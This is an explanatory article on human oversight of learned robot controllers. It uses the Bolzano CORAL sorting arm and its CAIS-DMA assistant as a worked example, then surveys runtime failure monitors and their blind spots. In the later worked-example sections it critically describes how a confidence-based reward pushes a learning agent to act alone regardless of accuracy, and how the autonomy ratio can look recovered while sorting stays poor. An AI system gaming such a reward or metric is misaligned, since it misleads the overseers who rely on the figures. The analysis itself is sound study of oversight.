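# Human oversight of collaborative robots and other learned controllers: when to intervene, who should do it, and how to present recommendations to operators

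## What is being overseen, and who can step in

Human oversight of a robot means watching how it performs, deciding when to override it, and choosing what it does instead. A conventional industrial robot repeats a fixed program behind a fence, so guards and a stop button provide most of this oversight. Oversight is harder when a machine has learned its behaviour from examples, because nobody has written down the rules it follows or can list in advance the conditions in which they fail. Some collaborative robots, or cobots, which share a workspace with people, learn this way. Driverless taxis raise many of the same problems for people who oversee them remotely.

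CORAL, a laboratory robot in Bolzano, Italy, is an arm above a conveyor belt that sorts red, green and blue objects into three boxes. A camera photographs each object, and software uses the colours in the picture to choose a box. When the software's confidence is too low, a worker beside the belt sorts the object by hand, a second camera follows the movement, and the software learns from it. In *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems*, Rimawi, Todescato and colleagues (2024) let the arm learn until it did much of the sorting alone, then switched off the lamps over the belt. Its performance collapsed, and the worker had to sort five objects in a row.

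*Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rimawi, 2025) calls this kind of machine a collaborative AI system, meaning that it has a learned model and works with people in a shared space towards a common goal. Here the model also keeps learning from the worker during the job.

### The controller, the monitor and the fallback

The learned controller, which roboticists also call a policy, is the model that chooses the robot's actions, having acquired its behaviour from data or demonstrations. The sorting arm's controller is very simple, since it only has to pick a box or ask for help. Vision-language-action models are at the other end of the range. They are large neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and put out arm movements. Even the most capable of them remain highly sensitive to lighting, to the shape and position of objects, and to the wording of the instruction,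 according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026). A change in the scene that looks trivial to a person can put the controller in a situation for which it has too few training examples, and nothing on the outside of the robot shows that this has happened.

A monitor is software that watches the controller while it runs and raises an alarm when it detects signs of a current or impending failure. The one in *RoboMonitor* (2026) checks each window of observations in about 180 to 200 milliseconds. In 40 trials on a real robot packing reels, it caught 15 of 18 failures, and predefined recovery routines corrected 13 of them. The monitor missed three failures and recovery did not work in two more, so even this system left five failures for someone else to handle.

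An intervention is any action that replaces or corrects what the controller would have done, such as a stop, a reset, a scripted recovery or a human takeover. Some interventions switch the machine to a fallback, a simpler and better understood behaviour for times when nobody should trust the learned controller. A dead stop, the fallback people tend to picture, is often a poor choice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a robot carrying a mug when a safety check blocks its next movement. The robot could set the mug down, but only if there is a suitable surface and a clear way to reach it. Afterwards it still has to confirm that the area is clear, the mug is stable and there is a task left to finish.

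The survey also warns that one fault can disable several safeguards at once if they share a sensor, a model or a clock. On the sorting line, a fallback that located objects through the belt camera would have received the same dark pictures as the controller it was supposed to replace.

### Three kinds of degradation

Rimawi defines degradation as a fall in the controller's performance from an acceptable level to an unacceptable one, but does not specify what level is acceptable or how to measure performance. The Bolzano work uses the autonomy ratio, the share of recent decisions that the machine made without asking a person. A factory might prefer to count wrongly sorted parts. The two measures can give different results, because an arm that puts red parts in the blue box with high confidence keeps a high autonomy ratio as long as nobody corrects it.

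The quickest kind of degradation is a sudden failure within a task. A controller that plans a short run of movements at a time may produce plans that contradict each other from one moment to the next, making the arm jerk into whatever is beside it. Agia distinguishes this erratic behaviour from stalled progress, where the arm stands still or moves consistently without getting anywhere. Erratic behaviour must be detected very quickly, while detection of a stall can usually wait a little, even though the arm has also failed at its task.

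A slow decline over many tasks looks different. Suppose dust settles on the camera lens over several weeks. The arm asks for help slightly more often, or misplaces one more part per shift, but every single run still looks ordinary. A monitor that judges runs one by one would detect very little, and the decline is visible only if someone keeps a tally across runs and reads it. The lights-out experiment falls between these two cases because the cause was instantaneous, but the measure, a ratio over the last five objects, took several objects to reach its lowest value.

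Learning on bad data can cause another kind of decline. The Bolzano arm recovered in the dark with the worker's help, but its performance fell again when the researchers switched the lamps back on, because it had adapted to dark pictures. This could happen even if the worker made no mistakes, since correct answers attached to pictures from abnormal conditions were enough to cause it. Rimawi connects the effect to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a neural network trains on new material. This kind of decline is the most awkward for an overseer because the intervention that corrected the first decline also led to the second, and the autonomy ratio looked healthy just before the lamps came back on.

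### The people around the machine

Real cobot deployments often involve operators, supervisors, technicians, engineers, safety specialists and the firms that integrate the system (Australian Cobotics Centre, 2026), although research on cobots tends to focus on one worker and one robot. The roles that matter most for intervention are co-worker, operator and manager. One person may hold all three in a small workshop, but they are still worth distinguishing because each role requires different information. Scholtz (2003) included this point in an early theory of the subject in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*.

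The co-worker shares the task and the space with the machine. This person sees the parts and the arm directly, can often notice a problem before any software does, and can respond within seconds by moving a part, correcting a choice or pressing the stop. These interventions mostly affect the current job. For example, *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025) describes a design in which a screen shows the robot's planned cut and the co-worker can drag the line to a better place. A separate fail-safe uses a hand-tracking camera and a knife with built-in sensors to protect the worker from the blade, even if the worker is not paying attention.

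The operator watches one or more machines, on site or remotely, and answers their requests. Operators usually see less of each machine than the co-worker does. In the meat-processing design, operators are called supervisors and have a signal light that indicates failures. Operators can take from seconds to minutes to respond, depending on where they are looking when the alarm comes and how long they take to work out what has gone wrong.

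Some teams divide the role. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots during training. A floor operator moved among the machines, called for takeovers and put objects back in place, while a teleoperator at a remote-control station guided the robots out of trouble. The floor operator got to know the recurring failures, and the teleoperator, whose skill was scarcer, did not have to spend time walking between robots. However, a missed failure is less serious in training than on a production line.

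Designers also deliberately reserve some powers for operators. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) lists a requirement that a human operator authorise any restart after an emergency stop, so a machine that halts on its own cannot resume until the operator approves. It also lists a requirement that the system notify the operator when a safety-critical operation changes mode, because an operator who is mistaken about the mode may do the wrong thing or fail to act.

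The manager sets thresholds, goals and permitted actions, and is accountable for the result. Managers work from logs and trend lines over hours or weeks, which is far too slow to respond to a falling part. But only they can change settings such as the confidence below which the arm must ask for help. They can also decide whether the arm keeps learning while the lights are out. Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues (2023) leave this last choice to managers in *CAIS-DMA*, a software framework for the same sorting robot. They describe a trade-off: an arm that learns in the dark recovers sooner but is more likely to relapse when the light returns, while an arm that stops learning relapses less but depends on outside support until then.

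### From suggestion to automatic action

The word "automated" does not specify which part of the work a machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On the sorting line, the camera takes the picture, the software estimates how likely each box is to be right, the software picks a box or calls the worker, and the arm moves. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A warning lamp automates the gathering and some of the analysis, and leaves a person to choose and act. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. The Bolzano worker, for example, started as a sorter, then became mostly a checker, and was a teacher again when the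 lamps went out.

Most disputes about authority concern the step from choosing an action to carrying it out. *Co-creation Design Patterns for Human-AI Teaming* (Emmanouilidis, Zotelli and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the possible arrangements, four of which form a working scale. Their practical differences are clearest when the person is busy, absent or unsure.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | If nobody responds |
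|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Offers options; a person decides and acts | No option takes effect |
| Acts if approved | Proposes an action and waits for a yes | The proposed action does not happen |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces an action that is about to start | The action goes ahead |
| Acts and reports | Acts, then informs a person, who can interrupt or cancel | The action stands |

A machine that acts without involving anyone would come after the table's last row. Engineers often describe the arrangements in the table as "human in the loop", where a person decides with the machine's advice, or "human on the loop", where the machine decides and a person can override it. Emmanouilidis and colleagues caution that people have a limited capacity to react to events in real time. This limit matters most for the veto, because a person who has only a fifth of a second to object cannot use it.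 Under the approval rule, a lack of response can also be unsafe, since a robot waiting for permission to put down a heavy load is still holding it.

A single machine can fall under more than one row. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes a software layer for governing robots. Depending on the site's rules, the layer allows for approval before an action, confirmation halfway through, a request for takeover, a forced stop and a review afterwards.

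The sentence "the system recommends an action" is therefore ambiguous. The summary of *CAIS-DMA* uses almost those words, but when the autonomy ratio drops below a threshold, the software computes its own decision, substitutes it for the arm controller's, executes it, and logs an override. On the scale above, that is "acts and reports", and the recommendation goes to another piece of software. One of the framework's two available actions is to hand the object to the worker, so a person can end up carrying out the recommendation without having had a say in it. In the stricter sense, a recommendation is a next action that software proposes to a person who can accept, change or refuse it. Regardless of the wording in its manual, whether a product offers one depends on who triggers the action and what happens if nobody answers.

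*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is behaviour. An operator may trust a recommendation but have no time to use it, or distrust it but follow it anyway under a heavy workload. Measures of reliance therefore cover what people do as well as what they report.

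### The order of the decisions

Whoever manages a line like the one in Bolzano faces decisions in a fairly fixed order. The decline has to show up in some signal, and the choice of signal determines which of the three kinds of degradation anyone will catch. The manager then has to decide which alarms justify an interruption, since a needless stop reduces output and a worker may lose a hand if a stop comes too late. When an alarm does call for action, either a machine or a person must act, and control has to pass over, and later back, without a gap in which nobody has it. A human can take over only if an operator is free, so staffing is part of the safety design. That operator needs to see the proposed action in a form they can judge in the time available, and must be able to accept it when it is right and refuse it when it is wrong. Finally, the manager has to test the whole arrangement before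 relying on it and settle beforehand who answers for a failure.

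## A worked example: a sorting robot that chooses its next action after its performance falls

On the Bolzano sorting line, software makes several of these decisions itself. With each object, it checks whether performance has fallen, decides whether to intervene, and chooses the next action. Diaeddin Rimawi, Antonio Liotta, Marco Todescato and Barbara Russo built the software and published its rules, so anyone can work out the chosen action by hand. This also reveals some assumptions about good performance that are easy to miss in the results.

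### The arm and its classifier

The robot's name, CORAL, stands for a collaborative assistant that learns through demonstrations. Fraunhofer Italia developed the robot, and the institute's project page, *CORAL*, gives the aim as flexible sorting. An operator shows the robot a new task and it learns by imitation, so the factory does not need a programmer.

Detection software separates each object from the background in the belt camera's picture and makes a colour histogram, a tally of how much of each shade the picture contains. From this histogram, a simple linear classifier estimates the probability that the object belongs in each of the three boxes. The probabilities add up to one, and the largest is the classifier's confidence. If it is at least 0.4, the arm puts the object in the corresponding box. Otherwise, the worker takes over and the classifier learns from that single example.

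Rimawi and Todescato tried three values for this threshold. At 0.33, the arm acted even when two boxes had almost the same probability. At 0.50, it needed much more training before it could work steadily. They therefore chose 0.40. Rimawi later replaced this figure with a formula that adds a small margin to the chance level. For three boxes, it gives 1/3 + 0.05, or about 0.38.

Both values are low. When the arm acts at a confidence of 0.4, the classifier estimates a 60% chance that the object belongs in another box. A "confident" decision on this line may mean only that one box scored slightly higher than the others. The worker can step in after a wrong choice, and the robot then switches to learning from the correction.

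To choose a realistic fault, Rimawi listed the robot's components and what each depends on. The classifier needs the detector, the detector needs the camera, and the camera needs the lamps, so a lamp failure can disrupt every decision the classifier makes. With the lamps off, a red cube produces a darker histogram than the red cubes in the training data. *GResilience* (Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues, 2023) warns that the robot may then drop objects or put them in the wrong box. Another person walking into view of the sensors can have the same effect.

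### The assistant

CAIS-DMA, the decision-making assistant that Rimawi and colleagues added to the robot, consists of a simulator, an actuator and a web display for managers.

The simulator lets managers try out faults without stopping the line. It feeds the classifier photographs of coloured cubes from CORAL's own camera, one at a time, and can darken them to imitate dimmed or failed lamps. By default, the first and last thirds of the pictures are normal and the middle third is disturbed. Each picture comes with the correct box, which replaces the worker's demonstration, so the simulated worker never makes a mistake, gets tired or looks away.

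The actuator runs on the real robot, where it tracks the autonomy ratio and overrides the classifier when the ratio is too low.

The web display plots the autonomy ratio over time and lets managers change settings such as the length of the window, the confidence threshold and the method for choosing actions. The assistant's log records the time and cost of every action as well as the overrides. The laboratory experiments involved a human operator and the robotic arm, and the group did not study whether managers can recognise a decline on the display or whether it helps them choose better settings.

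### The monitoring algorithm

The actuator keeps the most recent decisions in a queue. A 1 means that the classifier was confident enough for the arm to act, and a 0 means that it called for the worker. For each new object, the algorithm in Rimawi and colleagues goes through five steps:

1. Read the classifier's decision and its confidence.
2. Remove the oldest entry from the queue and add a 1 or a 0 for the new decision.
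3. Divide the sum of the entries by the length of the queue to get the autonomy ratio.
4. If the ratio is below the threshold, let the assistant choose the action instead.
5. Carry out the action.

Suppose the window is five objects long and the threshold is 0.6. If the last five decisions are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, the ratio is 3/5, or 0.6. This is not below the threshold, so the classifier's decision stands. If the classifier then calls for help with the next object, the oldest 1 drops out, the queue becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the ratio falls to 0.4. The assistant takes over the choice for this object and each one that follows until the ratio is back to 0.6.

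Step 5 follows step 4 without anyone's approval. Designers could add an approval step between them, but this would hold up the belt until someone answers.

The group also sets a threshold for the ratio, based on the robot's own history. They divide a run into three states. The steady state begins when the ratio first reaches 1, which means a full window without a call for help. The disrupted state covers the fall after a fault and the attempts to recover from it, and the final state begins when someone repairs the fault. The threshold is the lowest ratio the robot reached in the steady state. The robot has recovered when its ratio stays at or above this threshold for about as many objects as the steady state lasted.

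In the lights-out run that Rimawi and Todescato describe, the steady state lasted 34 objects and its lowest ratio was 0.40, a figure unrelated to the confidence threshold of 0.4. By this standard, the arm was performing acceptably even while it called for help with three objects out of five. An erratic robot therefore has an easy target to meet. If the lowest steady ratio is close to zero, almost any performance would pass, and Rimawi leaves open what should happen in that case.

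The thesis also changes what triggers recovery. The assistant starts its recovery work only when the ratio falls to zero, after five calls for help in a row. This makes it less likely to react to a brief dip, but an arm that consistently managed one object in five by itself would never trigger it. Rimawi reports that the method missed declines in rare cases, and questions whether a fall to zero is the right signal. Monitors for more complex robot controllers use camera images or planned movements, whereas this one uses only the classifier's confidence.

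### A score for each action

When the assistant steps in, it compares two actions for the object on the belt: the arm can sort it, or the worker can. The comparison method is called GResilience, from "green" and "resilience", because it balances a quick recovery against the environmental cost of getting there. Its simplest form gives each action *a* a score and picks the higher one:

S(a) = w_R × ε × N(1/ET) + w_G × (1 − ε) × [N(NHI) + N(1/ECF)]

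The first half of the formula is larger for faster actions because it includes 1/ET, where ET is the estimated time the action will take. ε is the classifier's confidence about this object, and w_R is the weight the manager gives to resilience. After each use of an action, the assistant moves its time estimate part of the way towards the actual time. In the thesis it moves the estimate halfway, so an estimate of six seconds becomes eight if the action took ten.

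The second half rewards greenness and has its own weight, w_G. NHI is the number of human interactions still available after the action, out of a maximum the manager sets. ECF is the estimated carbon footprint, which the assistant updates in the same way as the time. This estimate covers only the computing the classifier does to predict or learn, not the arm's motors. N stands for normalisation, which puts seconds, interactions and grams of carbon dioxide on a common scale.

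In this example, which uses invented inputs, both weights are 0.5. The arm is faster, so its normalised speed is 0.6 and the worker's is 0.4. The two greenness terms add up to 0.85 for the arm and 1.15 for the worker. At a confidence of 0.5, the arm scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.3625. The same calculation for the worker gives 0.3875, so the assistant calls the worker.

| Classifier's confidence | Score if the arm sorts | Score if the worker sorts | Action chosen |
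|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3625 | 0.3875 | Worker |
| 0.6 | 0.3500 | 0.3500 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 0.3375 | 0.3125 | Arm |

The assistant prefers the worker when confidence is below 0.6 and the arm when it is above. Between 0.4 and 0.6 it is more cautious than the classifier, which would have let the arm go ahead. Other inputs can make it less cautious. If the worker's lead in greenness shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10, the threshold falls to one third. With three boxes, the highest probability can never be lower than one third, so the assistant would never prefer the worker, however dark the pictures were. A small change in estimated carbon could therefore decide whether a person has any part in the recovery.

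The formula has no term for putting an object in the wrong box. Low confidence appropriately reduces the value of speed, but it also raises the weight on carbon and on the remaining human interactions. In the example, the assistant calls the worker at low confidence because the worker is the lower-carbon option. The calculation does not include the worker's better chance of being right.

The score also treats the worker's time crudely. Rimawi and colleagues acknowledge that they left out human cost and energy, so an interruption at the end of a long shift counts the same as one at the start. The earlier version of their score had separate weights for human labour and carbon, but the later version puts both under w_G, so a manager cannot penalise interruptions more heavily without also giving more weight to carbon.

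### A game and a learning agent

The group's other two methods choose between the same two actions. One treats the choice as a game between two players, both formulas inside the assistant. The resilience player's payoff is higher for fast actions, and the greenness player's is higher for actions with low emissions. If both players pick the same action, their payoffs double. The software looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone. If there are several, it takes the one with the highest combined payoff. If no such pair exists, it calculates a probability for each choice and uses those probabilities to select one.

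The doubling gives the players a reason to agree on one action. However, the published formulas treat human interactions in opposite ways, which makes the two methods hard to compare. The weighted score favours actions that leave more human interactions available, while the greenness player's payoff in the game rises when an action leaves fewer. Calling the worker uses up an interaction, so it lowers the weighted score but raises that player's payoff. If the game performs better on the robot, this difference could be the reason, rather than game theory.

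The remaining method is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Rimawi designed the reward to restore the arm's autonomy and improve the classifier's accuracy. The software calculates it by multiplying the classifier's confidence values since the arm last acted alone, then dividing the product by the number of objects in that period.

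Suppose the confidence is 0.5 for two objects in a row. If the arm sorts both, each earns a reward of 0.5. If the worker sorts the first, that object still earns 0.5, but the second earns only 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.125. Even if the worker's demonstration raised the confidence for the second object to 1, its reward would be only 0.25. The reward depends on confidence, not on whether the objects went into the correct boxes. An agent that learns from it therefore has a strong incentive to let the arm act alone, whether or not the arm sorts accurately.

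### Four runs on the real robot

Rimawi tested the three methods on CORAL and compared them with the robot on its own. Each run began with an untrained classifier. After the robot had sorted about 30 objects in a steady state, the researchers switched off the lamps and waited for the ratio to collapse. The assistant then chose the actions until the classifier had made five confident decisions in a row. Later the researchers switched the lamps back on and let the robot follow its own rules. The table gives the share of objects that the arm sorted by itself in each state.

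| Method | Steady | Disrupted | Final | Recovered in the dark | Recovered after the light returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.49 | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted score | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.39 | No | No |
| Game | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.43 | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.58 | Yes | No |

All three methods kept the arm working alone more often in the dark. Each improved on the unassisted robot by at least 21 percentage points, more than the 10-point spread between runs before the lighting changed. The researchers did only one run per method, though, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

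Recovery is a stricter test than the overall share, because the ratio must stay at or above the threshold for 30 objects in a row. The robot without an assistant recovered both in the dark and after the lamps came back on, and only the game did the same. The weighted score kept the arm busy for 76% of the objects in the disrupted state but never achieved a lasting recovery. According to Rimawi, it failed after the lamps came back on because of the long period of training on dark pictures.

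With reinforcement learning, the arm sorted more objects without help in the dark than it had in good light, and this result is the hardest to interpret. The arm had seen more examples by then, which may explain part of the increase. But an arm that acts when it should ask for help would produce the same figures, and the reward encouraged that behavior.

Even the basic counts are somewhat uncertain. The thesis gives the worker's share in the unassisted disrupted state as 0.47. Rimawi and Todescato count 44 human interactions in 82 objects, a share of 0.54, in what appears to be the same run of 208 objects. The discrepancy is too small to change the comparison with the assisted runs, but it is a reason not to read much into differences of a few percentage points.

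#### Carbon emissions

The emission figures printed for the robot without an assistant almost certainly have the wrong exponent, 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁵, and need correcting before any comparison. Rimawi gives this robot mean emissions per object of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ in the steady state and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ in the disrupted state, but gives a steady-state figure of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ for each of the other three runs. As printed, the unassisted robot emitted about ten times as much while doing the same work. Yet Rimawi describes the four steady states as similar and reports that the robot without an assistant emitted the least.

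With this correction, the mean emissions in the dark were 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ without an assistant, 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ with the game, 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ with the weighted score and 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ with reinforcement learning. The methods ranked in the same order in the simulated runs, which supports the correction. Reinforcement learning therefore gave the robot more autonomy but produced nearly three times the computing emissions of the robot without an assistant.

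These amounts are small compared with the emissions of the whole installation. In a separate test, the robot sorted 266 objects in two hours and used 0.6 kilowatt-hours of electricity, equivalent to 0.198 kilograms of carbon dioxide, or about 0.7 grams per object. If the classifier's figures are also in kilograms, as Rimawi's definition suggests, the classifier accounts for roughly 0.02 of those 0.7 grams. Moving the robot's software from three computers to one halved the total, which saved more than ten times as much as any difference between the methods. The assistant controls only a small part of the emissions, even though it weighs carbon against recovery time for every object.

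#### Simulated runs

Rimawi ran each method 100 times in the simulator to see whether the results would repeat. With darkened pictures, the disrupted state lasted an average of 138 objects without an assistant, 122 with the weighted score, 118 with the game and 115 with reinforcement learning, about a sixth less than without an assistant. When the simulator imitated an attacker who tampers with the colours in the pictures, the four averages barely differed, all falling between 62 and 65.

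The simulations make the ranking of the methods more credible than single runs could, but the advantage they show is modest. One important discrepancy is that the robot using the weighted score recovered faster than the plain robot in the simulator but did not recover at all on the real line in the laboratory.

### What the autonomy ratio leaves out

The autonomy ratio ignores whether the arm's decisions were correct, so it needs no inspection of the finished boxes and responds within a few objects. However, the ratio can easily recover even when the arm's decisions have not improved.

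Suppose the lamps fail and the classifier calls for help with every object, so the ratio is 0. A manager could raise the ratio to 1 within five objects by lowering the confidence threshold from 0.4 to 0.33. One of the three probabilities is always at least one third, so the arm would never call for help again. The curve on the managers' display would show a complete recovery, even if the pictures contained no colour information and the arm put only about a third of the objects in the right box by luck.

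The assistant can inflate the figures in less obvious ways. When it overrides a call for help, the arm sorts an object the classifier was unsure about. The published algorithm still adds a 0 to the queue, because it records the classifier's decision before the override. But the shares in the table of real runs appear to count the actions the robot took, so the override would count as autonomy. If the manager also lets the classifier learn from its own prediction, the guess becomes a training example. The classifier will then be more confident about similar objects, and the ratio itself will rise, even if the guess was wrong.

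Rimawi and Todescato partly guard against this. Their version of the monitor waits until the arm has finished before it records a 1, which gives the worker time to correct a mistake. A corrected object counts as human work. This catches only the errors the worker notices, and an autonomous arm is meant to let the worker spend less time watching it.

The simulator could have provided a better check because it includes the correct box for every picture. Rimawi compares the methods by recovery time, fluctuation around the threshold, carbon emissions and dependence on the worker. All four could improve while the arm put more and more objects in the wrong boxes. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the assistant makes the arm more independent after a fault, but not that it makes the arm sort better. On a production line, a manager could measure sorting accuracy cheaply by having someone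 check a small sample of the objects that the arm sorted alone and plotting the errors beside the ratio.

### The second decline

Performance falls a second time because training on dark images changes the same model that had worked in good light. When the images are bright again, the robot's confidence drops, it starts requesting help again, and the worker has to reteach it colours that it could identify an hour earlier.

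In all four laboratory runs, the arm sorted a smaller share of objects on its own after the repair than during the fault. In the run without an assistant, the worker handled 47% of the objects while the lamps were off and 51% after they came back on, so the repair caused at least as much extra work as the fault. In the other three runs, the robot had an assistant during the fault but not after the repair, which may explain part of the drop.

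Managers can avoid much of this relapse by stopping the classifier from learning during the disturbance, but the robot then depends on the assistant until the fault ends. Rimawi and colleagues advise managers to simulate both options on their own system before choosing.

The better option depends largely on how long the fault will last, which the manager may not know. If a technician can replace a failed lamp in ten minutes, learning from dark pictures is hardly worth the relapse. If the factory has permanently moved the line to a dimmer hall, a robot that doesn't learn from them would need help indefinitely. The source of the labels also matters. A worker's demonstration in the dark at least gives the correct box for an unusual picture, while a prediction that the assistant pushed through may train the classifier on its own mistake.

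Rimawi suggests treating the repair as a new disturbance and keeping the assistant on. In a further experiment, the researchers switched repeatedly between normal and disturbed conditions, and the robot without support coped worse as the changes went on. They divided the number of autonomy ratio readings below the threshold by the number at or above it. Over four successive changes, the robot alone scored 0.35, 0.36, 1.6 and 1.4, so in the last two most readings were below the threshold. With reinforcement learning, the figures were 0.04, 0.05, 0.17 and 0.03. The improvement is large, but it is in the autonomy ratio, and the learning used the same reward, which favours acting alone.

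The thesis also suggests, as future work, keeping several models and switching between them. One model would recognise the current conditions and select the classifier trained under them, so that training in the dark would not overwrite what the robot had learned in the light. A simpler version would save a copy of the classifier when the lamps fail and restore it after the repair. Both approaches require recognising which change has occurred. The autonomy ratio is not enough for this, because it falls in the same way when the lamps fail and when someone repairs them.

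## Detecting that a learned controller is failing

Monitors for controllers more complex than the sorting arm's can use camera images, planned movements and the network's internal activity. They compute a failure score from these at every planning step and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

### What a monitor can measure

Many recent monitors watch vision-language-action models, which are built from networks pretrained on pictures and text, then trained further on recordings of robots at work. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on two of these models, X-VLA (0.9 billion parameters) and π0.5 (3.6 billion).

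At each planning step, the model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, takes new pictures and plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. Most of these models form a plan by refining random noise, so the same picture can lead to several different plans. Monitors use both the overlap and the variation.

| Signal | What raises the score | A failure it can miss |
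|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | The scene differs from the training data | A part slips from the gripper in a familiar scene |
| Disagreement among sampled actions | Plans drawn from the same picture scatter widely | Every sampled plan contains the same mistake |
| Inconsistency between successive plans | The new plan departs from the rest of the old one | The arm stands still |
| Lack of task progress | The task is no closer to completion than before | A collision between two checks |
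| Internal activations | The network's activity resembles that in failed runs | A kind of failure absent from those runs |
| Predicted scene | The planned movements lead to a scene typical of failed runs | A kind of failure absent from those runs |
| A vision-language model's answer | The model judges from pictures that the task is going badly | A fault that does its damage before the answer arrives |

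### Comparing one plan with the next

Agia and colleagues introduced the Sentinel monitor in 2024. One of its two detectors, STAC, compares overlapping plans. Suppose each plan covers ten movements and the robot carries out five before it plans again. The last five movements of the old plan and the first five of the new one cover the same moments. STAC draws many samples of each plan, measures how far the two sets of overlapping movements differ, and adds up the differences over the run. The total rises when the arm starts to jerk between incompatible plans.

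A controller can produce consistent plans while the arm stands still. To catch these stalls, Sentinel sends video of the run and a question about the robot's progress to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. Agia tested Sentinel on simulated pushing, covering and box-closing tasks and on a real robot that tucked a chair in.

Both detectors have practical drawbacks. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that vision-language models are slow and raise an alarm only once a mistake is visible. STAC needs many samples, which take a lot of computation to draw from a large model. Seligmann and colleagues could not run it in real time with 32 samples per plan, so they computed its scores from recordings.

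Their own detector, action chunk consistency, needs only the plan that the robot is about to use:

1. Take the part of the previous plan that the robot has not carried out.
2. Measure the average distance between its gripper positions and those in the new plan for the same moments.
3. Divide by the range of the gripper's movement in the new plan, because a disagreement of one centimetre matters more during a slow, precise insertion than during a fast sweep across the table.
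4. Blend the result with the previous score, giving 90% of the weight to the old value and 10% to the new one.

The blending prevents a single sensible change of plan from causing an alarm, but it also delays alarms. If the disagreement jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the blended score takes seven planning steps to pass 0.5.

### Unfamiliar scenes and scattered plans

FIPER, the monitor that Römer and colleagues developed, checks both what the controller receives and what it plans. It needs no examples of failure.

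Its unfamiliarity score compares the outputs of two neural networks that process the controller's encoding of the scene. The first has fixed random weights, and engineers train the second to reproduce the first one's output on successful runs. The second network matches the first accurately only for scenes like those in its training data, so a large difference between the outputs indicates an unfamiliar scene.

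To score the plans, FIPER samples a batch of them and estimates their entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Variance would be misleading because a robot can often pass an obstacle on either side, and variance grows with the distance between the two routes. If 32 sampled movements fall into two equal clusters, left and right, their entropy is 1 bit however far apart the clusters are. If they spread evenly over eight directions, the entropy is 3 bits, which suggests that the controller has no clear plan. FIPER adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

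VLA-FAIL checks for unfamiliar activations in the controller's last layer before the output. It measures their Mahalanobis distance, which is how far they are from their average over the training data, relative to how much they normally vary. It calculates this distance separately for each future movement in the chunk and keeps the largest value. It raises an alarm if either this distance or the inconsistency between plans crosses its threshold. This catches more failures than requiring both to cross, as FIPER does, would with the same signals, but it also raises more false alarms.

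### Learning from failed runs

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that learns from successes and failures. Engineers record the controller's internal activations during both kinds of run, then train a small network to estimate the likelihood of failure from them. The activation patterns for success and for failure are each similar enough across tasks that the monitor also works on tasks it wasn't trained on. The tests covered three vision-language-action models, in simulation and on real robots. The drawback is that engineers must let the robot fail often enough to collect examples, which can be costly and dangerous.

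Some failures are recognisable only from what the robot has just tried to do. An object lying on a table is normal before a grasp, a sign of failure after the arm should have lifted it, and correct after the arm has put it down. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, therefore use a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change in response to the robot's actions. Their monitor works in four steps:

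1. A pretrained video network encodes the most recent camera frames.
2. A predictor combines this encoding with the planned action chunk and predicts the encoding of the scene that should follow.
3. Another network processes all the predictions so far and gives a failure score between 0 and 1.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches the threshold for that moment in the run.

Training requires only the final outcome of each run. This saves a lot of labelling, but the early part of a failed run then counts as failure even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

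Foresight needs no access to the controller's internal activations, so engineers can try a trained monitor on a different controller. A monitor trained on π0.5 had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on ACT, a simpler controller, but one trained on ACT had a ROC-AUC of only 0.56 on π0.5. ROC-AUC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One possible reason for the difference is that π0.5 sometimes misses an object, picks up another and then returns for the first. A monitor trained only on ACT may mistake this recovery for a failure.

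The world model takes about 183 milliseconds per planning step on a data-centre graphics processor, which may be too slow for fast tasks. *ReAP* (2026) describes a related monitor that avoids part of the wait because it can also raise an alarm from camera observations alone, before the controller produces its next plan.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Conformal calibration is a way to set the threshold without any examples of failure. The engineer records successful runs and notes the highest score in each. Here are 19 invented scores in ascending order:

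0.11, 0.13, 0.14, 0.16, 0.17, 0.18, 0.19, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23, 0.25, 0.26, 0.28, 0.29, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.41, 0.74

Suppose the manager accepts false alarms on 5% of successful runs. The engineer adds one to the number of runs and multiplies by 0.95, which gives 20 × 0.95 = 19. The threshold is therefore the 19th score, 0.74, and the monitor raises an alarm when a run's score exceeds it. If the next successful run is done under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking highest and causing a false alarm. If the manager accepts 10%, the threshold is the 18th score, 0.41.

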